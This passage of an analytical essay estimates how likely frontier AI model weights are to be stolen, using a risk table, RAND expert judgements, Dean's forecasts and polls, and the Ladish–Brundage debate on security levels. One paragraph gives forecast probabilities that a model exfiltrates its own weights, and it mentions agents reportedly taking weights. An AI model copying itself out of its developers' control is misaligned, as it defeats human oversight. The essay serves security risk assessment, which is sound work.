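| Route | Tight | Middle | Loose |
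|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders (people × chance of turning × chance of success) | 20 × 0.001% × 10% = 0.00002 | 500 × 0.01% × 10% = 0.005 | 1,000 × 0.2% × 10% = 0.2 |
| Criminal groups | 1 × 0.1% = 0.001 | 1 × 0.5% = 0.005 | 3 × 1% = 0.03 |
| Routine state operations | 0.2 × 1% = 0.002 | 0.2 × 10% = 0.02 | 1 × 20% = 0.2 |
| Top-priority state operations | 0.02 × 10% = 0.002 | 0.05 × 30% = 0.015 | 0.2 × 60% = 0.12 |
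| Accidents | 1 × 0.1% = 0.001 | 2 × 0.3% = 0.006 | 4 × 1% = 0.04 |
| Expected thefts a year | 0.006 | 0.051 | 0.59 |
| Yearly risk | 0.6% | 5% | 45% |

The loose column's figure of 1,000 people comes from Dean, who assumed that about that many employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in late 2024. The 0.2% comes from converting Dean's figure for compromised staff.

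The roughly 20 lab-years without a known theft partly test these estimates. If every theft became public, the chance of such a record would be 89% in the tight case, 36% in the middle case and about 1 in 130,000 in the loose case. The loose case is therefore plausible only if most thefts stay secret (if a quarter became public, its chance would be 5%) or if the danger has grown so recently that the early years are weak evidence. Both are possible, but I put much more weight on the middle case than on the loose one.

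Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

- Cutting access from 500 people to 20 lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 4.5%.
- One routine state operation a year, instead of one every five years, raises it to 12%.
- Using the 1% smuggling rate for insiders raises it to 42%.

Restricting access looks hardly worthwhile in the first line only because the middle case assumes trustworthy staff. At the smuggling rate, the same cut in access would lower the risk from 42% to about 6%. A company that is unsure which rate applies to its employees therefore has a strong reason to give fewer people access.

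### Over several years and several companies

A yearly risk of 5% sounds tolerable until it accumulates:

One company over five years: 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 23%

Five companies over five years: 1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup> = 72%

| Case | One company, one year | One company, five years | Five companies, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.6% | 3% | 14% |
| Middle | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| Loose | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |

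The last column matters most to the public, because a thief who wants a frontier model can take one from whichever company has the weakest security. To keep the five-year risk across five companies below 10%, each would have to hold its yearly risk to about 0.4% (1 − 0.9<sup>1/25</sup>), which is lower than the yearly risk in the tight case.

These calculations treat the companies' risks as independent, but the companies buy the same chips and use much of the same software, so their risks are linked. In the extreme case, where a thief always steals from all five or none, the chance of any theft in five years falls from 72% to 23%, but each theft takes all five companies' weights. The calculations also hold the risk constant. If expected thefts at one company started at 0.051 a year and rose by half every year, its five-year risk would be 49% instead of 23%.

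### What the experts expected

RAND has collected the most careful expert judgements, but those judgements don't estimate the chance of a theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, senior staff at AI companies and two experts on insiders. They asked how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then showed the experts draft scores, collected objections, held in-person workshops to debate them, and settled on a rough average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

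A score describes one operation by the most capable attackers in a class, against an average technology company with ordinary security. It counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Suppose a theft takes four steps and the attacker has a 60% chance at each:

0.6<sup>4</sup> = 13%

The true chance would probably be higher, because a team that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. But an AI company should have better security than RAND's average firm. RAND also thinks its scores may be too low, since the experts don't know every method that states use. So the scores are useful for ranking attackers but can't serve as q. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs, criminals and insiders, but much less about states, which account for most of the intrusion risk in the middle case.

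In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Dean built the forecast from RAND's levels, his own estimates and anonymous polls at two workshops on AI security. At the first workshop, in November 2024, 21 of 27 people (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030.

The poll recorded agreement, so 78% isn't the probability of a theft. But a person who agreed presumably thought the chance was above 50% over the remaining 5.1 years, which implies a minimum rate:

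−ln(0.5) ÷ 5.1 = 0.136 thefts a year

0.136 ÷ 5 companies = 0.027, or 2.7% per company per year

If the people who agreed had 80% in mind, the figure would be about 6%. The middle estimate of 5% is between these two, which is mildly reassuring, although people who attend a workshop on AI security may worry about theft more than most. About two years have passed since the poll without a known theft. At a rate of 0.136 a year, that would happen 76% of the time, so it doesn't yet show that the poll was wrong.

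In January 2025, a second group of about ten people gave even odds (51%) that 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if officials chose them to avoid it. That works out at:

1 − 0.49<sup>1/200</sup> = 0.36% per person

The group also estimated a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights. If that estimate is right, more than half of such thefts would stay hidden from the government for at least a month, and the public might not learn of them until much later.

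Dean defines a security level more precisely than RAND does. A company reaches level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing them in under two months. Repeated attempts could still succeed within a few years, as in the first section's 95% example.

Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 3 by December 2026, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027. The first date has now arrived, and the Financial Times report suggests his forecast for level 3 was about right or slightly optimistic.

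The totals above exclude theft by the model itself. Dean put the chance of successful self-exfiltration below 1% for December 2026, 4% for August 2027 and 30% for December 2027, in a scenario where AI research accelerates enormously during 2027. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm by the end of 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had taken OpenAI weights. Their estimate of the chance that the theft happened could be higher, because a theft that nobody confirms in time counts as a "no".

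### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but that this takes so many resources that they have to choose their targets (Ladish, 2024). Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade, thought most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3 and needed SL5. He thought they wouldn't get there by themselves, because it might take five years of research and roughly a third of a company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind its rivals.

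In Ladish's examples, Chinese hackers got the plans of the F-35 fighter by starting with its less secure suppliers, and also took 22 million personnel records from the US government. Lapsus$, a loose group he described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft. It got into Nvidia by tricking people, without using any previously unknown software flaws.

Some sceptics doubt that SL5 is achievable at all. They argue that nothing could give even an 80% chance of protecting a file in daily use for two years against a state's highest-priority spying. They also expect companies to replace the hardest requirements, such as complete isolation, with weaker versions and call them equivalent.

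In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replies to this kind of pessimism. He accepts that security is hard and that companies can't afford to protect everything. He would give up on keeping most know-how secret and, like RAND, concentrate on the weights because the file is enormous and few people need to handle it directly. He argues that, with the right hardware, a data centre could work like a vault that lets answers out through narrow, well-understood channels.

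Brundage also points to things people have protected successfully. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, although many people would like to. The organisations behind secure web browsing routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The cost needn't fall on one company, because governments can pay for research into better chips and companies can share designs.

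Both lists of examples leave out the denominator. Ladish doesn't count the operations that failed, and Brundage doesn't count the keys that thieves copied without anyone noticing. The closest thing to a rate for whole organisations comes from the four large losses of classified data between 2010 and 2023. If we spread them over the 18 organisations that make up the US intelligence community:

4 ÷ (14 years × 18 organisations) = 1.6% per organisation per year

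That figure is a minimum because it includes only losses that became public. It also covers organisations with far more experience of spies than any AI company has. It makes the tight case's 0.6% look hard to reach. At 1.6% a year each, five companies would have a 33% chance of at least one theft in five years.

In the formula, Ladish's "almost any target" means a q near 90% for a top-priority operation. Using 90% instead of 30% in the middle case raises the yearly risk only from 5% to 8%, because that case assumes one such operation every 20 years. With one every year, the risk would be 61%. If Brundage's vault worked and cut the chance of success for all state operations to 1%, the yearly risk in the middle case would fall to about 2%, mostly from insiders, criminals and accidents.

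The clean record doesn't refute Ladish, who notes that most of the targets in leaked NSA documents never appeared in public reports of attacks.

The prison figures support Brundage on one point. The plans, records and source code on Ladish's list are useful in small pieces and, like phones, easy to slip out, whereas weights are more like prisoners, though only at companies that measure what leaves. Brundage and Ladish disagree less than their titles imply, since Brundage was describing what a company could build and Ladish what companies had built by 2024. Ladish also calls the problem solvable without new science.

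The sceptics' 80% test is demanding, but a company that passed it could still lose its weights. An 80% to 90% chance of withstanding an operation for two years implies a 5% to 11% risk of theft in each year the operation lasts (0.8<sup>1/2</sup> = 0.89 and 0.9<sup>1/2</sup> = 0.95). If a company faced such an operation a tenth of the time, its average risk would be about 0.5% to 1% a year. So SL5 could be worth having even if it were far from certain to protect the weights.

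In Dean's first poll, 63% agreed that no company would achieve SL5 without legal pressure and government help, and 56% disagreed that a $100 billion government effort could put SL5 in place within six months. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Mehta reports.

Brundage suggests that stealing a model should cost much more than building one. That standard gets harder to meet as models get more expensive. He puts the cost of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, at around $1 billion, which is also RAND's upper limit for a top-priority operation. If a model's defences cost $1 billion to beat, stealing it would be pointless if it cost $100 million to build, but would save a state $4 billion if it cost $5 billion.
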